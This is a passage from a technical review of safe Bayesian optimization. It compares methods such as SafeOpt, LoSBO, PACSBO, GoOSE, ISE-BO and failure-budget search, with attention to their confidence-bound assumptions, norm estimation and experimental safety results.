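They then ran SafeOpt on one such function, with a correct Lipschitz constant and a safety threshold slightly below the function's average value. Of 10,000 runs, 2,862 made an unsafe evaluation when β was 2. None did with the computable formula, δ = 0.01 and the true norm of 10. With the same formula and δ but the norm wrongly set to 2.5, 1,338 runs were unsafe, compared with the roughly 100 that a 1% failure rate allows.

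These two failure counts come from the least favourable of 100 functions, with 10,000 runs on each. In the table, final performance is the share of the distance from the threshold to the maximum that the search had covered after 20 evaluations. The last row shows LoSBO, an alternative algorithm discussed below.

| Method | Runs that never got started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
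|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, computable β, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, computable β, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, computable β, B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

The average failure rates are much lower than the worst-case rates, and with B = 2.5 the average is below the permitted 1%. But the theorem covers every function that meets its assumptions, and a user cannot tell in advance whether their machine will behave like an average function or like the worst one.

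Fiedler and colleagues accept that a fixed β can be a useful rule of thumb, and they cite its successful use on robots. But they object that a user can find a good value only by trial and error, which means accepting some failures first. A problem in which no evaluation may be unsafe rules out this tuning.

### Why nobody can look up the norm

The computable formula still needs B, the bound on the RKHS norm. Engineers often know how strongly a machine reacts when they turn a dial, or the highest value a measurement can take, but the RKHS norm depends on much finer detail. For many common kernels, it weights rapid variations more heavily than slow ones. With the squared-exponential kernel, the weight grows so quickly with frequency that a ripple too small to show up in the readings can dominate the norm.

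Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns realistic prior knowledge into a number. Some descriptions approximate the norm from the function's values at a finite set of settings, but these give only lower limits. The 4.25 above, for example, comes from two exact values, and further values could only raise it. A safe search needs an upper limit, and its readings are also noisy. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), a later summary for control engineers, concludes that engineers cannot currently bound the norm reliably from established knowledge.

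A very large guess for B can stop the search. With B = 20 in the worked example, β is about 23.7 after the first reading, and the lower end of the band at x = 0 is −0.38, so the reading of 2 is not enough to certify x = 0 itself. Repeating the test helps only a little, because readings at x = 0, however many, cannot certify any setting more than 0.1 away. If the candidate settings are farther apart than that, the search never leaves the seed.

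The same thing happened in 68% of the runs in the table when B was twice the true norm. It is also unclear what a cautious guess would be, because engineers can't judge from experience whether 20 is high or low for a given machine.

### When the kernel is wrong

A function's norm depends on the kernel, so a wrong kernel can also make the bound B invalid. For example, the hill 2k(x, 0) has a norm of 2 under its own kernel, whose length scale is 1, but an infinite norm under a squared-exponential kernel with a length scale of 2. No value of B would then be valid, so the formulas for β would not apply to this function.

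Fiedler and colleagues tested this kind of error with Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions than the squared-exponential kernel does. When the model's length scale was four times too long, roughly a tenth of the SafeOpt runs were unsafe. (They report 12.57% of all runs but 9.43% for the worst function. At least one figure must be wrong, since the worst function's unsafe rate cannot be below the average.) A length scale five times too short made the search less effective. Using the wrong kernel family with the right length scale made hardly any difference.

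In practice, many users estimate the length scale from the readings during the search, and the formulas for β do not allow for this. For ordinary Bayesian optimization, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2019) proposed a remedy that gradually shortens the length scale and raises the norm until the model can represent the true function. But Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues point out in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) that this method gives no safety guarantee and does not indicate when the model has become rich enough.

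### LoSBO: a slope limit and a noise limit

Fiedler and colleagues' own solution is to take the Gaussian process out of the safety rule. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), relies only on the Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the size of the noise. After a reading y at setting x, it certifies every x′ for which

y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

This is SafeOpt's Lipschitz rule with y − E as the lower bound. The true value at x can never be below y − E, so under these assumptions every evaluation is certain to be safe. The Gaussian process still guides the choice among certified settings, but a bad model can only waste evaluations, not make them unsafe. Users can adjust β and the kernel freely, even in the middle of a run.

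With L = 1 and E = 0.1, LoSBO uses the reading of 2 at x = 0 to certify every setting within 1.9 of that point. SafeOpt's Lipschitz rule, under the sound β of 5.7, would certify only settings within 1.41. This difference helps explain why LoSBO finished ahead of SafeOpt in the table, even though SafeOpt had the correct kernel and norm.

Noise can push a reading below the threshold even when the true value is at or above it. An operator may mistake such a reading for a violation and trigger an emergency stop. To prevent these false alarms, Fiedler and colleagues suggest setting E to twice the real noise limit, as they did in their experiments. In the example, this reduces the reach from 1.9 to 1.8.

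LoSBO needs no assumptions beyond those of the 2015 theorem, but it lacks the theorem's guarantee that the search eventually finds a near-optimal setting. Fiedler and colleagues could not carry over that proof, and they suspect that LoSBO explores badly on some unusual functions, although they found none in their tests. The safety guarantee also does not strictly cover Gaussian noise, which has no upper limit.

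The zero violations in the table are weak evidence, because the experimenters computed L from the true function and added 10%, which a user can't do. When every violation matters, a user can't estimate L from data either, because the tests needed for the estimate would already have to be safe. Fiedler and colleagues reply that L can come from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, while Tokmak and his co-authors consider it about as hard to obtain as the norm. L does have the advantage that an engineer can dispute a claim that the output changes by at most 3 units per turn of the dial, but has no way to check a claim that the norm is at most 3.

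For some systems, both the slope and the norm are enormous near the safety limit. Suppose that a controller setting a multiplies the error at every time step. With a = 0.9999 the error slowly dies out, and with a = 1.0001 it grows exponentially, so over a long run a tiny change in the setting causes a huge change in the result. Tokmak and colleagues use this example to argue that a single bound for the whole range of settings is too pessimistic inside the safe region, where the function is often much smoother.

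### Estimating the norm from data

If the norm cannot come from prior knowledge, one might estimate it from the readings. The norm of the Gaussian process's prediction is easy to compute and approaches the true norm as readings accumulate, but it does so from below, and underestimating the norm is dangerous.

The algorithm PACSBO (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) corrects for this in two stages. It first trains a small neural network, on artificial functions with known norms, to predict the true norm from the norm of the prediction and the density of the readings. It then generates many random functions that agree with the readings and checks that the network's estimate exceeds their average norm by a statistical margin. If the check keeps failing, PACSBO multiplies the estimate by a safety factor chosen by the user.

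In an illustration where the true norm was 1, an estimate had to exceed 5.71 to pass this check with 5 readings, 2.96 with 20 and 1.71 with 50. The estimate is therefore most cautious at the start, when there are the fewest readings. The theorem behind the estimate assumes that the true norm is no larger than the average norm of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail, especially when the true norm is large, the readings are few and the random functions are too tame. They left a proof of safety to later work.

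The 2025 paper supplies that proof. Its method generates 1,000 random functions that fit the readings and sorts them by norm. It discards those with the largest norms, up to about 8% of the functions at the chosen accuracy, and takes the largest remaining norm as B. The proof assumes that the true norm comes from the same distribution as the other 1,000, in which case it is unlikely to exceed nearly all of them. A neural network can raise the estimate, but the proof does not depend on it. The method also estimates separate norms for small regions around the tested settings, so that roughness elsewhere does not slow the search.

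Tokmak and colleagues tested the estimate on 200 artificial functions with norms between 1 and 10, and it was too low for two of them. On a function of norm 5, SafeOpt with B = 25 failed to find the optimum within the available evaluations, SafeOpt with B = 1 made unsafe evaluations, and the new method found the optimum safely. The new method also tuned the controller of a real Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor-driven rotating arm balances upright, in 30 evaluations without a violation.

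The safety theorem is weaker than those figures suggest. At the accuracy used in the experiments, it guarantees with 99% confidence that the whole run is safe with a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. It also assumes that the true function was drawn in the same way as the computer's random ones. The 200 test functions were generated in much the same way as the method's own, so they hardly test this assumption. Tokmak and colleagues concede that it amounts to a prior belief about f. They defend it by arguing that a guessed B is also a prior belief, and one that measurements cannot correct.

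### Simulating the noise, or the whole function

The formulas for β also depend on R, the noise limit. Some sensors produce occasional extreme errors that no value of R covers, and in some experiments the noise is much larger at certain settings than at others. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* replaces R with simulation. For every reading, the method draws many random errors from a model of the noise and records the largest. With ε̄₁, …, ε̄ₜ for these recorded maxima, the multiplier is

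βₜ = B + √(λ (ε̄₁² + … + ε̄ₜ²)) / σₙ

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of K(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ and always lies below 1. The user needs a noise model that a computer can sample from, and still needs the norm.

In the paper's demonstration, the noise had heavy tails and grew in proportion to the setting. A search with the usual formula made an unsafe evaluation, and the new method did not. However, the usual formula used a noise parameter of R = 0.00001, while the real noise had a scale of 0.1 at a setting of 0.5. That mismatch may have contributed more to the violation than the heavy tails did.

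In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) simulate f as well as the noise, which removes the need for β, the norm and the slope limit. The user specifies a recipe for random functions, such as a sum of chosen basis functions with random coefficients. After each reading, the computer generates many functions from the recipe and adjusts each one to agree with the data, allowing for simulated noise. The confidence band runs from the lowest to the highest of these functions at every setting. If the true function is another draw from the same recipe, it will probably lie inside the band. The recipe can generate functions with sudden jumps, which the common smooth kernels handle badly.

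The number of simulated functions determines how reliable the band is. A standard theorem requires 21,338 of them for 1,000 settings and a 10% chance of a miss. In one example, only 41 of those functions touched the edge of the band, and a refined theorem that counts such functions afterwards required 674 in the final batch and 1,877 in total. The method tuned a Furuta pendulum in 20 evaluations while keeping the arm within 90 degrees and the rod within 45 degrees of their target positions.

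The safety theorem applies to each evaluation separately. With a 10% chance of a miss at each step, it gives no useful guarantee for a run of 20 evaluations, because the permitted risks add up to 200%. Tokmak and colleagues leave the effect of a wrong recipe to future work. A recipe that is too tame would cause the same problem as a norm that is too low.

### Limiting the rate of violations

Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, give up the demand that every evaluation be safe. The user of their method, SAFE-BOCP, chooses a tolerated violation rate α, and the method keeps the share of unsafe evaluations at or below it:

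(number of unsafe evaluations among the first T) / T ≤ α

If the constraint readings are noisy, the safety guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ, and the user must know a limit on how often large reading errors occur. The constraint function can have any shape, and neither the kernel nor the norm has to be right. The method sets the width of its band by online conformal prediction, which uses feedback on past decisions to correct later ones.

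A guarantee with so few assumptions is possible because the search can always re-evaluate a seed setting known to be safe, and each re-evaluation lowers the violation rate. The target rate cannot be zero, however, because that would again require assumptions about the function.

The guarantee suits the violation-budget problem. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a drug company that wants to limit how many of its trial molecules have side effects. With α = 0.05, a campaign of 100 evaluations may include up to five unsafe ones, and nothing limits how severe each one is.

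The table compares what a user must know to use each method and what the user gets in return. All the methods also need a seed set.

| Method | What the user must know | What is then guaranteed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt with β fixed at 2, 3 or 4 | A suitable kernel | Nothing | Frequent violations on some functions |
| SafeOpt with computable β | Kernel, norm limit, noise limit, slope limit | Whole run safe with probability 1 − δ | No practical way to find the norm limit |
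| LoSBO | Slope limit, absolute noise limit | Whole run safe with certainty | No proof that it finds a good setting |
| PACSBO (2024) | Kernel, and random functions at least as rough on average as the true one | Norm estimate high enough with probability 1 − δ | No proof of safety |
| Norm estimation (2025) | Kernel, noise limit, and random functions whose norms are distributed like the true one | Whole run safe with about 89% probability at the tested accuracy | True function may be unlike the random ones |
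| Simulated noise (2025) | Kernel, norm limit, a noise model | Whole run safe with high probability | Still needs the norm limit |
| Simulated functions (2026) | A recipe that could have produced the true function, a noise model | Each single evaluation safe with high probability | No useful assurance for a whole run |
| SAFE-BOCP | A tolerated violation rate, a limit on large noise errors | Share of unsafe evaluations stays below the target | Permits violations of any severity |

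## Choosing which safe experiment to run next

If the confidence band is valid, every certified setting is safe, and the rule for choosing among them affects only how many evaluations the search takes. That number matters when each evaluation takes a day of network operation or a session with a patient.

### SafeOpt and the edge of the safe set

SafeOpt evaluates the potential maximizer or expander with the widest interval. Suppose it starts at x = 9, the maximum of the earlier function with 21 settings, using the kernel and β of the worked example. A reading of 3 there gives a lower bound of 2.77, which certifies every setting from 6.5 to 10 as safe. SafeOpt next tests 6.5, the most uncertain of these settings. The upper bound at 6.5 is only 2.13, below the lower bound at 9, so 6.5 cannot be the best setting. Testing it could only help certify settings further left, whose upper bounds are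 all below 2.1.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause object in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* that SafeOpt reduces the uncertainty along the whole boundary of the certified settings, even where the result doesn't help the optimization. With one parameter this takes few experiments, because an interval has only two ends. But a 10 × 10 square of certified settings has 36 settings on its edge, and a 10 × 10 × 10 cube has 488 on its surface.

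SafeOpt can also waste evaluations inside the safe set. It picks the most uncertain setting among the potential maximizers, which is often not the most promising one.

### StageOpt: expand first, then optimize

*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) splits the search into two stages. Its algorithm, StageOpt, certifies settings as safe and defines expanders as SafeOpt does. The first stage ignores the objective and evaluates the expander with the widest confidence interval for any constraint. It ends when all the expanders' constraint intervals are narrower than a chosen accuracy ε, or after a fixed number of rounds. The second stage runs the ordinary upper-confidence-bound rule on the objective within the safe set.

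Unlike SafeOpt, StageOpt does not compare the interval widths of a constraint and the objective, so the two can have different units. The two stages can also use different measurements. For example, a clinician could ask only whether a stimulus is comfortable in the first stage and measure its benefit in the second. The second stage works even when a patient can say only which of two settings is better.

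StageOpt still explores the whole boundary before it starts optimizing. Most of this first stage is wasted if the best setting lies close to the seed, and a short budget may run out before the second stage begins.

### GoOSE: expand only where the optimizer wants to go

Turchetta and his co-authors turn the order around. Their algorithm, GoOSE (Goal-Oriented Safe Exploration), is an add-on to any ordinary optimizer that ignores safety. It keeps two sets. The pessimistic set contains the settings certified so far. The optimistic set contains the settings that could still earn a certificate if the constraint took its most favourable plausible values. To build the optimistic set, GoOSE starts from the certified settings and repeatedly adds every x for which some z already in the set has

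high(z) − L·d(x, z) − ε ≥ h

The search then runs as follows:

1. The ordinary optimizer suggests a setting x* from the optimistic set.
2. If x* has a certificate, GoOSE evaluates it.
3. If not, GoOSE ranks the uncertified settings by their relevance to x*, for example by the length of the path from each of them to x*. It finds the highest-ranked one that a single test might certify, and evaluates the most uncertain certified setting that could do so.
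4. Step 3 repeats until x* either gains a certificate or drops out of the optimistic set. In the second case the optimizer has to suggest something else.

In the example that starts at x = 9, an upper-confidence-bound optimizer would never suggest a setting below 6.5, because the upper ends of the confidence band there are about 2 and the reading at x = 9 was 3. GoOSE would therefore run no experiments at the left edge. But if the kernel's variance is too small, the optimizer will wrongly rule out the region beyond the edge, and GoOSE will not explore it. The search also becomes less safe, because this example uses the same model to certify settings as safe, and too small a variance makes its confidence band too narrow.

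Turchetta and colleagues prove that the search is safe with high probability for any ranking in step 3. They also show that it needs at most about as many safety tests as full exploration would, and that apart from these tests the optimizer behaves as if it had been given the safe set at the start.

GoOSE had lower average regret than SafeOpt and StageOpt on 40 random functions of one parameter and 10 of two parameters, with a larger lead on the latter. Regret is the gap between the best safely reachable value and the value at the tested setting. The functions were drawn from the Gaussian process that the algorithms used as their model, and the multiplier β was 3. The test suits GoOSE well because the same function served as objective and constraint. Settings on a boundary near the safety threshold therefore perform poorly by definition, and every test there adds to average regret, even if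 it opens up a better region.

### The test that tells most about other settings

SafeOpt, StageOpt and GoOSE use the width of the band to decide which test is most informative. But a reading at x may not settle whether some other setting is safe, even if the band at x is wide. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2022) directly measures how much a reading at x would help determine whether another setting is safe.

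Let Ψ(z) be 1 if setting z is safe and 0 if it is not, and let p be the model's probability that z is unsafe. The uncertainty about Ψ(z) is its entropy:

H[Ψ(z)] = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The entropy is largest, at ln 2 ≈ 0.69, when safe and unsafe are equally likely, and it falls to zero as the model becomes certain. The value of testing x for learning about z is the expected drop in this entropy:

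I(x, z) = H[Ψ(z)] − average over possible readings y of H[Ψ(z) | y at x]

The algorithm, called ISE, finds the pair (x, z) with the largest I(x, z), where x must be certified, and evaluates x. The setting z can be anywhere because this step doesn't test it.

The average over readings has no exact formula, so Bottero and colleagues replace the entropy with a bell-shaped curve that nearly matches it. With m = (μ(z) − h)/σ(z), the number of standard deviations between the prediction at z and the threshold, the approximation is

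H[Ψ(z)] ≈ ln 2 · exp(−m² / (π ln 2))

and the average entropy left after a test at x becomes

ln 2 · √((1 − r)/(1 − cr)) · exp(−m² / (π ln 2 · (1 − cr))), with c = 1 − 2/(π ln 2) ≈ 0.08

One test at x would remove a share r = ρ²σ²(x)/(σ²(x) + σₙ²) of the variance at z, where ρ is the model's correlation between the values at x and z. The test is valuable when r is close to 1 and the prediction at z is near the threshold.

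In the worked example, after the single reading of 2 at x = 0, the criterion gives these values:

| Test at | Standard deviation there | Setting z it informs most | Information I(x, z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.0 | below 0.001 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.2 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 1.3 | 0.27 |

Choosing the setting with the widest band would also have led to 0.8. The two approaches differ when some readings are noisier than others. If the noise at positive settings has a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.1, a test at 0.8 is worth only 0.07, while one at −0.8 is still worth 0.27. The bands at the two settings are equally wide, so SafeOpt does not distinguish between them.

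ISE needs no Lipschitz constant and no list of candidate settings. However, it must search over x and z together, which doubles the number of variables and becomes hard when there are many parameters. It also only explores. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2026) extends ISE to optimize the objective f. The extended algorithm, ISE-BO, also computes how much a reading at each certified setting would reveal about the highest value of f in the safe set. It then evaluates the setting where either this quantity or ISE's original one is largest. Both quantities measure information, so they can be combined without a weight, but the comparison works best when the objective and constraint have a similar scale.

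Under the 2022 theorem, if the safe set stops growing, the uncertainty inside it eventually vanishes, but the set may have stopped growing too early. The later paper proves a stronger result, that ISE-BO certifies the whole reachable set as safe and identifies the best value in it. This proof covers only a finite list of settings, although one of the method's attractions is that it doesn't need such a list.

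### How ISE-BO compares with SafeOpt

In its main comparison, *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* tests each algorithm for 100 evaluations on 50 pairs of random objective and constraint functions of two parameters between −1 and 1. SafeOpt and ISE-BO both used the confidence band to certify settings as safe, so they differed only in how they chose tests. They performed about equally well. A rule that chose tests within the safe set only for their information about the optimum did very badly, because its criterion did not favor tests at the edge of the set. When a single function served as both objective and constraint, that rule did about as well as the others, since the edge was often a promising place for the optimum too.

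The reported safety violations averaged 0.001 each for ISE-BO and SafeOpt, and 0.379 for a rule that ignored the constraint. The paper labels these figures as percentages, but they are probably fractions, since a rule that ignores the constraint is unlikely to break it in fewer than one of 250 tests. If so, ISE-BO broke the constraint about once in 1,000 evaluations.

ISE-BO showed clear gains in two special cases. In one, a function of one parameter stayed very close to the safety threshold for a long stretch between the seed and the best setting. ISE-BO crossed this stretch, while SafeOpt crossed it quickly only with a well-chosen Lipschitz constant. In the other, tested with four and then six parameters, the noise differed between two halves of the range. ISE-BO found better settings over 30 runs because it measured where the readings were more informative. In a simulated Furuta pendulum,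 the two algorithms were again about equal. The preprint's abstract includes the phrase "improved data-efficiency", but the journal version omits "improved".

### What regret bounds add

Convergence theorems such as SafeOpt's concern the final answer and ignore how poor the settings tested along the way were. That loss matters when each evaluation is also a day of service or a treatment. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* limits the cumulative regret, the sum of the losses over all T evaluations. Its algorithm, SGP-UCB, tests random members of the seed set for T′ rounds, then applies the upper-confidence-bound rule to the certified settings. With probability at least 1 − 3δ, the total satisfies

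R_T ≤ V·T′ + β √(C₁ T γ), with C₁ = 8 / ln(1 + σₙ⁻²)

Here V is an upper bound on the difference between any two values of f, and β and γ (the maximum information gain) take their values at round T. For common kernels the right-hand side grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per evaluation tends to zero. The loss is measured against the best setting anywhere that clears the threshold by a margin ε, which is a stricter standard than the best setting in SafeOpt's reachable set.

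The bound assumes a finite list of settings, a varied seed set, and that f and g are random draws from Gaussian processes with known kernels. A quadratic constraint on two parameters requires six suitable seeds, and a cubic one on four parameters requires 35. For the squared-exponential kernel, the required number grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

The formula for T′ currently has no practical use. With the values used in the experiments (100 settings, 500 rounds, noise of 0.1 and ε = δ = 0.01), it requires more than 70,000 evaluations of the seeds. The first phase instead ended once the safe set had not grown for 20 rounds, or after 100 rounds at the latest. The best algorithm then depended on the number of seeds. SGP-UCB beat StageOpt and the multi-constraint version of SafeOpt when there were many seeds, but did poorly when there were few. StageOpt did comparatively well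 with a middling number.

### Borrowing data from related tasks

A better selection rule can save some evaluations, but data from similar machines can save more, because the search then starts with narrower confidence intervals. In *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues (2022) learn the Gaussian process from earlier runs, such as tests of the same robot under other conditions. Neural networks supply its mean and kernel. Where the earlier data are sparse, the learned model falls back on a plain Gaussian process. The variance and length scale of this plain process are also chosen from the earlier data, to make the confidence intervals as narrow as possible while still containing the readings as often as they should. Rothfuss and colleagues report that the learned model sped up existing safe methods on benchmark functions and on a high-precision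 motion system, without a loss of safety.

Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026), in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, use data from another antenna to help tune the tilt of a new mobile-network antenna while keeping enough users covered. Their algorithm, CoSBO, first compares antennas on beam width, for which data already exist. It picks the antenna whose results correlate best with those of the new one and copies ten of its data points for tilt, which the model weights less than the new antenna's own measurements. SafeOpt-MC, the version of SafeOpt for several constraints, then continues the tuning.

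On 15 simulated networks, CoSBO found the best tilt about seven evaluations sooner than SafeOpt-MC alone, which would save about a week at one evaluation a day. For beam width, the gain was small and came early in the run. Copying from the least correlated antenna neither helped nor slowed the search. Castell Blasco and Bouton don't report how many evaluations were unsafe, so it is unclear how the copied data affected safety.

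### When the earlier tasks differ

Borrowed data can produce false certificates. Suppose a similar machine gave a reading of 2 at a setting where the new machine has no data. If the worked example's model assumes a correlation of 0.9 between the machines, the lower end of the new machine's band at that setting is 0.89, so the rule certifies the setting. If the real correlation is 0.5, the lower end should be −0.75, and the setting has about a 13% chance of being unsafe.

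Measurements on the new machine would eventually correct the model, but the first few evaluations are dangerous because nearly all the evidence comes from elsewhere. In one illustrated run of CoSBO, the copied data created three separate safe regions, and the algorithm explored all of them. This is useful because a search from one seed cannot cross an unsafe gap, but the safety certificates in the distant regions are based on data from another antenna.

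Correlation is also a weak test of whether a certificate will carry over, because two perfectly correlated curves can lie on opposite sides of the threshold. Castell Blasco and Bouton's simulations hid part of this problem because they rescaled every function to run from 0 to 1 using its true minimum and maximum, which an operator would have to estimate. Castell Blasco and Bouton propose a minimum correlation as a safeguard but have not tested one.

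Learned priors carry a similar risk. Rothfuss and colleagues assume that the earlier functions and the new one are independent draws from the same random process. If the new machine reacts more sharply than any of the earlier ones, the learned length scale is too long and the confidence band too narrow, even if the model was well calibrated on the old data.

A cautious user can use data from earlier tasks to choose the next test but not to certify that it is safe. The safety guarantee then depends only on the new machine's own measurements and on assumptions made independently of the earlier tasks. Each test expands the safe set no more than it would without the earlier data, but a misleading earlier task can waste evaluations without weakening the safety guarantee.

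## Why the most informative experiments are the hardest to certify

Every rule for choosing the next safe test, including the information-theoretic criterion of ISE, picks from settings already certified as safe. The most informative tests usually lie outside that set, because tests are most informative where the model is most uncertain, and that same uncertainty prevents certification.

### A ceiling on what a certified test can reveal

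If the model's standard deviation at a setting is σ(x), one evaluation there provides

information = ½ ln(1 + σ²(x)/σₙ²)

This is the single-reading version of the log-determinant formula for γ. It gives information in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. As σ(x) grows, the information increases, but the certification rule μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ h becomes harder to satisfy. The table shows both effects for the worked example after its one reading of 2 at x = 0.

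| Setting x | Standard deviation | Information from a test (nats) | Lower end of band | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 1.78 | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 1.59 | 0.79 | yes |
| 1 | 0.80 | 2.08 | −0.39 | no |
| 3 | 1.00 | 2.31 | −1.98 | no |

The certification rule is the same as σ(x) ≤ (μ(x) − h)/β. Putting this limit into the first formula gives the most that a certified test can provide:

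information ≤ ½ ln(1 + (μ(x) − h)² / (β²σₙ²))

At x = 3 the predicted value is 0.02 above the threshold. If that prediction stayed the same, the rule would not certify x = 3 until the standard deviation had fallen from 1.00 to about 0.01. A test there would then provide 0.006 nats of information, compared with 2.31 now.

A wider confidence band further reduces the most information a certified test can provide. With β = 2, the most informative certified tests are at the edges of the safe set, near x = ±0.82, and provide about 1.96 nats. With the theoretically sound β of about 5.7, the edges move in to x = ±0.32 and the maximum drops to 1.23 nats.

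Testing a certified setting also reveals little about whether that setting is safe. With β = 2, a certified setting has at most a 2.3% chance of being unsafe under the model, which leaves at most 0.11 of a possible 0.69 nats of uncertainty about its safety. The test is therefore valuable mainly for what it implies, through the kernel, about neighbouring settings.

### Uncertainty that ignores the results

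With a fixed kernel, the values of the readings do not affect σ. If the first reading in the worked example had been 20 or −20 instead of 2, the standard deviation at x = 1 would still be 0.80. An engineer whose machine had just reacted ten times more strongly than expected would take the next step more carefully, but the Gaussian process only shifts its prediction and does not widen its band. Re-estimating the kernel after each reading would widen the band, but the formulas for β do not cover that case.

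Far from the data, the estimate of harm comes almost entirely from the prior, the assumptions made before any test. At x = 3, the predicted value is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 1.00, nearly the same as the prior values of 0 and 1. Whether the rule certifies such a setting therefore depends on the prior mean that the user assumed.

Data analysts often subtract the average of the readings before fitting a model. If the only reading is 2, the assumed average is 2 and the model predicts 2 everywhere. The standard deviation never exceeds 1, so with β = 2 the lower end of the band never falls below the threshold of 0, and a single test certifies every setting, however remote. Checking against other models would catch this error only if at least one of them assumed a lower average.

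A sharp drop between two tests would also go undetected. After the second reading of 1.5 at x = 0.8, the model predicts 1.86 at x = 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.14, so the lower end of the band is a comfortable 1.59. If the true function plunged to −5 between 0.3 and 0.5 and recovered, the band would be the same, because no reading came from that interval. The kernel assigns such a plunge almost no probability.

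Real equipment can fail abruptly. A control loop is either stable or unstable, and a line-following robot either keeps the line in view or loses it. Girbés-Juan, Moll and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cautious Bayesian Optimization* that Gaussian processes are too smooth to model sudden jumps, and that an engineer cannot tell from a "stable" result how close the machine came to instability.

### What caution costs

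The certified steps shrink as the search approaches the limit. With the kernel and β of the worked example, a single reading of 2 certifies settings up to 0.82 away, a reading of 1 up to 0.46, a reading of 0.5 up to 0.22, and a reading of 0.25 up to 0.07. A reading of 0.2 is too low to certify even the setting that produced it.

A safe search moves most slowly near the safety limit, which is often where the best settings are. Girbés-Juan and colleagues note that the optimal operating point is usually close to an operational constraint.

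Caution can also keep the optimizer from ever finding the best setting. In the earlier SafeOpt run, a strip of harmful settings separated the safely reachable set from the maximum at x = 9. A user who samples only inside the safe set can't tell whether anything better lies beyond the strip. Finding out requires a second safe seed on the far side, some other source of information about that region, or a willingness to risk testing a harmful setting.

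### Buying information with failures

Algorithms with a violation budget take the last option. Marco, von Rohr and colleagues (2020), in *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures*, allow at most B failures in T evaluations and adjust the risk according to how many failures and evaluations remain. Their method needs no safe seed.

The method first draws a plausible best value u from a distribution fitted to the model. It then scores each setting by how likely the function is to pass through u there, multiplied by how steep the function would be. A function that crosses an extreme level probably does so near its optimum, so these crossings help locate the optimum.

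A second part of the method sets ρ, the probability of meeting all constraints that the next test must have. It works with z, the number of standard deviations that corresponds to ρ, and changes z after every test:

change in z = (z_safe − z) · Γ/F + (z_risk − z) · F/(2E)

Here Γ is 1 if the last test failed and 0 otherwise, F is the number of failures left, and E is the number of evaluations left. The targets z_safe and z_risk correspond to probabilities of 99% and 1%. ρ falls slowly when there are no failures and rises after each failure, by more when few failures are left.

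Marco and colleagues start with ρ at 10%. If 10 failures and 100 evaluations are allowed, a failure on the first test raises ρ only to about 18%, while a failure that leaves only one more allowed raises it to about 99%. While ρ is at most 50%, the search may jump to regions with no data, although its score still favours settings that are likely to be safe. Above 50%, ρ becomes a strict requirement.

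Marco and colleagues ran this method 50 times on each of two artificial test functions, with B = 10 and T = 100. They compared it with two constrained methods that do not account for the budget and had to stop when it ran out. Regret in the table is the gap between the best safe value found and the true best.

| Method | Regret, 6 parameters | Safe evaluations, 6 parameters | Regret, 10 parameters | Safe evaluations, 10 parameters |
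|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected improvement with constraints | 0.33 | 68% | 0.75 | 15% |
| Entropy search with constraints | 0.14 | 61% | 0.74 | 16% |
| Excursion search with a failure budget | 0.09 | 90% | 0.70 | 28% |

With six parameters, the new method made better use of its failures, although its lead over entropy search is small compared with the spread between runs. With ten parameters, no method came close to the optimum. The 28% figure is hard to reconcile with a limit of 10 failures in 100 evaluations, unless most runs ended long before 100 evaluations. The comparison does not include SafeOpt or any other safe method, so it can't show how much allowing ten failures helps compared with allowing none.

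Xu, Jones and colleagues (2021) did make that comparison in *VABO*, and they budgeted the size of the violations instead of their number. They tested it on a detailed simulation of a vapour compression system, the kind used in air conditioners. The search adjusted the expansion valve and two fan speeds to reduce power consumption, while the refrigerant leaving the compressor was supposed to stay below 331 K (58 °C).

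Each violation uses up budget equal to the square of the excess temperature, so a budget of 10 allows ten violations of 1 K or one of about 3.2 K. The algorithm tests the setting with the highest constrained expected improvement among those with a probability of at least 1 − ε of staying within the remaining budget. If the Gaussian process is right and ε is 1% for each of 20 tests, the whole run has a probability of at least 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, of staying within budget.

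With a budget of 10, the system used about 9% less power after 20 steps than at the best initial safe setting. The search was much faster than a SafeOpt-type method and slightly faster than ordinary constrained Bayesian optimization, which exceeded the same budget more than tenfold. Doubling the budget to 20 added little benefit.

However, the new method beat the safe one even with a violation budget of zero. Xu and colleagues suggest that the safe method wasted evaluations enlarging its safe set where this did not help the optimization. Part of the advantage therefore came from better-directed tests rather than from violations. The evidence also comes from only one simulated machine.

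### When a failure is cheap enough

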